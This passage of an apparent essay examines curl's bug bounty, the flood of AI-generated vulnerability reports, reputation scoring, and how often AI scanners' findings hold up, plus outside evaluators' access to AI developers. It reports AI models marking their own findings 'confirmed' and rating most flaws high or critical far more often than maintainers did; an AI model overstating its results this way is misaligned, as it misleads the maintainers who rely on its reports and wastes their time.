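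The reporters bore almost none of this burden. With a 5% chance of success, a claim to have found a low-severity flaw was worth $25 on average, which was too little for a day of research but enough for five minutes with a chatbot. In later years the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies. Its rules (HackerOne, 2026) allowed payment only after the project had fixed the flaw and published a notice about it. False reports therefore cost the fund nothing, but the maintainers still had to read them. The project received a fifth of each award, which gave the maintainers a small financial reason to accept reports, but they still rejected more than 95% of them in 2025.

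Payment ended on January 31, 2026. In *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, Stenberg wrote that fewer reports were coming in, though some were still AI slop. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he reported that slop was no longer a problem and that the number of reports was higher than ever. By late May the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026).

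### Whether ending the payments helped

When curl stopped paying for bug reports, it also moved them from HackerOne to GitHub, so removing the money wasn't the only possible reason the bad reports declined. Curl returned to HackerOne on March 1. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg wondered whether the move to GitHub had caused the lull in February, and whether going back would bring the slop back. It didn't, so the change of platform can't explain the lasting improvement.

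Better AI models explain more of it. In December 2025, while curl was still paying, *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* credited AI tools with finding all three confirmed vulnerabilities then waiting for publication. When Stenberg informally asked other open-source developers in April, people from 27 projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend. These projects had probably not all just stopped paying for reports.

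The evidence from other paying projects is mixed. HackerOne gave Stenberg figures showing that the number of reports to Ruby, Node.js and Rails, which also paid, had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the previous year. So a reward alone was not enough to cause a flood like curl's. But some paying projects were flooded soon afterwards. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) describes more than 30 reports in the month from December 15, more than its volunteers could handle. The security company Sophos, which offers up to $80,000 for a flaw, says that AI has dramatically worsened its ratio of valid to invalid reports.

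Log4j, a widely used logging library, comes closest to a comparison case because it kept its bounty. In *Addressing AI-slop in security reports* (2026), the maintainer Piotr Karwasz counted 32 reports in the 17 months to November 2025, then 50 in the next three months. He estimated that perhaps one in 20 described even a minor genuine issue. In *Lessons from Log4Shell*, around April 2026, he put the totals since July 2024 at 140 reports and 10 published vulnerabilities. That is one in 14, while curl, without a bounty, was confirming about one in six or seven. This fits the idea that money attracts bad reports. However, Log4j's rate was already lower than curl's before reports surged, and some of its recent reports may still lead to published vulnerabilities.

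The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j and many other projects, could compare paid and unpaid reports directly. People could report flaws in some of its projects either to Apache, without payment, or through huntr.com, an outside platform that offered bounties. In *huntr.com discontinued*, Apache says that most reports through its own process now involve AI, but that those from huntr.com seemed especially "sloppy", and it stopped accepting reports from the platform. Both groups had access to the same AI models, so better models can't explain the difference. Apache gives no figures, though, and huntr.com may attract less experienced people for reasons other than money. Apache also suspects that the closure of other bounties contributed to the surge in reports. If so, some of the people who left curl may have gone elsewhere.

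Money probably attracted many of curl's worst reports, but better models would have raised the confirmation rate even if curl had kept paying. It is clearer that ending the bounty did not stop people from finding real flaws. By November, Stenberg had counted 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026, nearly as many as in the whole paid period. AI companies found some of them by scanning the code themselves. AI had also made flaws much easier to find, so the result is weak evidence about critics whose work still takes weeks.

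Unpaid reporters can still want recognition. A confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue, and the project normally credits whoever found it. In *Scrutinize our assessments* and the posts below it, Stenberg describes a reporter who demanded a CVE for a bug that required a web address beginning with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. When curl refused, the reporter appealed to MITRE, the organization that settles such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times between February and June, then agreed with curl.

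### Charging people to report

Readers often suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report, perhaps returning it if the report was good. If the deposit were $50 and a low-severity flaw earned $500, someone with a 5% chance of being right would lose about $22 on average, while someone with a 50% chance would gain $225. A deposit would therefore deter careless guesses without much affecting people who had done the work.

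Stenberg preferred to drop the bounty rather than charge a fee. Taking payments from people all over the world is complicated and would mean handling refunds, disputed charges and complaints. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for it. He also thought a fee was a hostile way for an open project to treat people, and that it would keep out some who had found real flaws. Friedman and Resnick had the same objection to entry fees. The objection is stronger without a bounty, because a volunteer would be risking $50 to help the project for free. Stenberg has not ruled out charging a fee later.

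A developer that subtracts points from its own AI critics, as in *SWE-Critix*, has none of these practical problems.

### How reputation scores work

HackerOne already penalizes some reports by deducting reputation points instead of money. According to *Introducing Reputation*, a reporter gains 7 points for a flaw that the owner fixes and 2 for a duplicate of one, if the original report is still open. Under *Report States*, the reporter loses 5 points if the owner closes a report as "not applicable" and 10 if the owner closes it as spam. An "informative" report, which is accurate but needs no action, leaves the total unchanged. Reporters with a low total can file only a limited number of reports over a set period, while a high total helps them get invited to private bounties.

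A second score, Signal, is the average number of points per report. HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* says the platform calculates it only after more than three reports have closed. When Node.js was overwhelmed in January 2026, it began requiring a Signal of at least 1.

How strict this threshold is depends on how owners classify bad reports. If a share x of someone's reports leads to a fix and the rest are closed as "not applicable", the average is 7x − 5(1 − x), which reaches 1 when half the reports are good. If the rest are closed as "informative", the average is 7x, and one good report in seven is enough to reach 1. Reporters know the difference, and Stenberg says some of them argue with the team to have a rejected report closed as "informative".

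He found the scores to be only a mild deterrent. Experienced reporters care about them, but a newcomer who loses points or gets banned can open another account the next week. Node.js ran into the same problem. It first let newcomers without a score file a few reports, then barred them starting February 19. They now have to contact the security team through a chat service before they can report anything. Friedman and Resnick's model predicts this treatment of newcomers when people can easily take new names. The restriction did not stop the heavy flow of reports. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which hosts Node.js, counted 65 in March alone.

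Curl's awards suggest that a project might miss many flaws if it accepted reports only from people it already knew. By October 2024, 27 people had earned its 69 awards. The top five had earned 44, including 25 that went to one person. The other 22 people, with one or two awards each, found the remaining 25 flaws, more than a third of the total.

Other platforms set different penalties. Intigriti never takes points away for an invalid report, because it doesn't want to punish occasional errors. Cantina takes away 3 points for a rejected finding and gives 5 for an accepted serious finding but only 1 for an accepted minor one. A reporter who cares only about points should therefore report a minor flaw only when at least 75% sure of it, but a serious one when at least 38% sure.

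### When most reports are true

Curl's reports improved, but the work didn't get easier, because a true report needs a fix, a test and often a public notice, while a false one only has to be refuted. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty on March 27, 2026, because AI was finding flaws faster than volunteers could repair them. The fund had tried to prevent this by paying only for repaired flaws and giving projects a fifth of the money, but that share didn't provide enough people to do the repairs. Node.js depended on the fund, so its own bounty stopped too, as the project explains in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

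Many reports to Node.js now describe real bugs that don't threaten security, and many are duplicates, according to the foundation's first update of 2026. Anyone with a capable model can find these bugs, so keeping them secret achieves little. In February the project's security lead proposed handling nearly all reports in public. Meanwhile, a language model compares incoming reports with the project's rules about what counts as a vulnerability and gives each a confidence score before a person reads it.

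Curl's maintainers took July off and accepted vulnerability reports that month only from customers with support contracts. Since October 26 they have required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. They hope outsiders will help judge and fix these flaws, and they accept that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit them. Stenberg sees little risk that someone will mistakenly publish a serious flaw as a minor one, because it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. The team has also raised its standard for calling a bug a vulnerability, which makes its later confirmation rates hard to compare with earlier ones.

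### What AI critics found in curl

Companies have used their own models to look for flaws in curl, without any payment from the project. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg describes a scan in May with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The report listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed", but the confirmation came from the model itself. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, three were behaviors that curl's documentation already described and one was an ordinary bug.

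In June a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits, apparently working with OpenAI's models, gave curl a list of 22 issues. By June 12 the team had confirmed one as a vulnerability, according to *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. In November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source programs, sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdicts:

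| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 findings (91%) described something real, though only 11% were vulnerabilities. These critics mostly exaggerated how much real flaws mattered and rarely invented flaws.

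Confirmation rates also don't measure how valuable a single discovery can be. In September an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner reported one of the worst flaws found in curl in a long time. In principle, a malicious server could use it to run its own code on a victim's computer, although Stenberg thinks a successful attack would be very difficult. The curl project shortened its release schedule by two weeks to deliver the fix.

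### Anthropic's ledger of findings

Anthropic also publishes totals for all the open-source software its models have examined. On November 2, 2026, the dashboard from Anthropic (2026) showed the following:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
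| Reported to maintainers without one | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, far above the 11% that curl's team confirmed in November but close to the 91% that described something real. Anthropic's figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because no attacker could normally reach the code (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The firms also work for Anthropic, while it is the maintainers who lose time on a report that doesn't matter.

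Repairs take time and many maintainers have a backlog, so the low number of patches doesn't mean that most of the reports were false. In May the dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, according to a message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), so the patched share has since doubled from 6% to 12%. Some of the unpatched reports may be wrong, but these totals don't show how many.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, checked the individual entries around the end of August. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 202 marked as fixed, 245 withdrawn and 2,096 others reported to maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) gives a later VulnCheck count of 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported. Together these nearly match Anthropic's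 total of 5,087 reports, but Anthropic counts nearly three times as many patches. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in August, when the dashboard showed 421 patches, and could not explain it.

Garrity doubts Anthropic's rate of valid findings partly because withdrawn and duplicate entries outnumber fixed ones. That is weak evidence, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it replaces it with an edited version. His comparison of severity ratings is more convincing. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

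The ledger does make it harder to hide failures. Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description, including Claude's severity rating. Anyone can later check that the description hasn't changed, and withdrawn entries stay listed. Short sellers face no such requirement, so one who abandons an accusation can delete the report.

### Who judges an AI developer

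AI developers also receive reports about their own software, and AI has changed how they handle these reports. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) notes that Google stopped accepting AI reports in March. In an ordinary bounty, the developer pays for a report and decides whether it is valid, so it can save money and avoid embarrassment by rejecting a valid one. Curl reduces the incentive to do this by publishing rejected reports, which lets outsiders check its decisions.

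Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let some outside evaluators publish their own conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes terms that give six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements that let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

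Unlike a bug hunter, who loses the award when the owner rejects a report, these evaluators can publish a finding that the developer disputes. The developer still has influence because it decides whom to let in, so an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, the opposite of a short seller's incentive. OpenAI's evaluators also work within an agreed scope, so a flaw they had no permission to look for can stay out of the report without any redaction.
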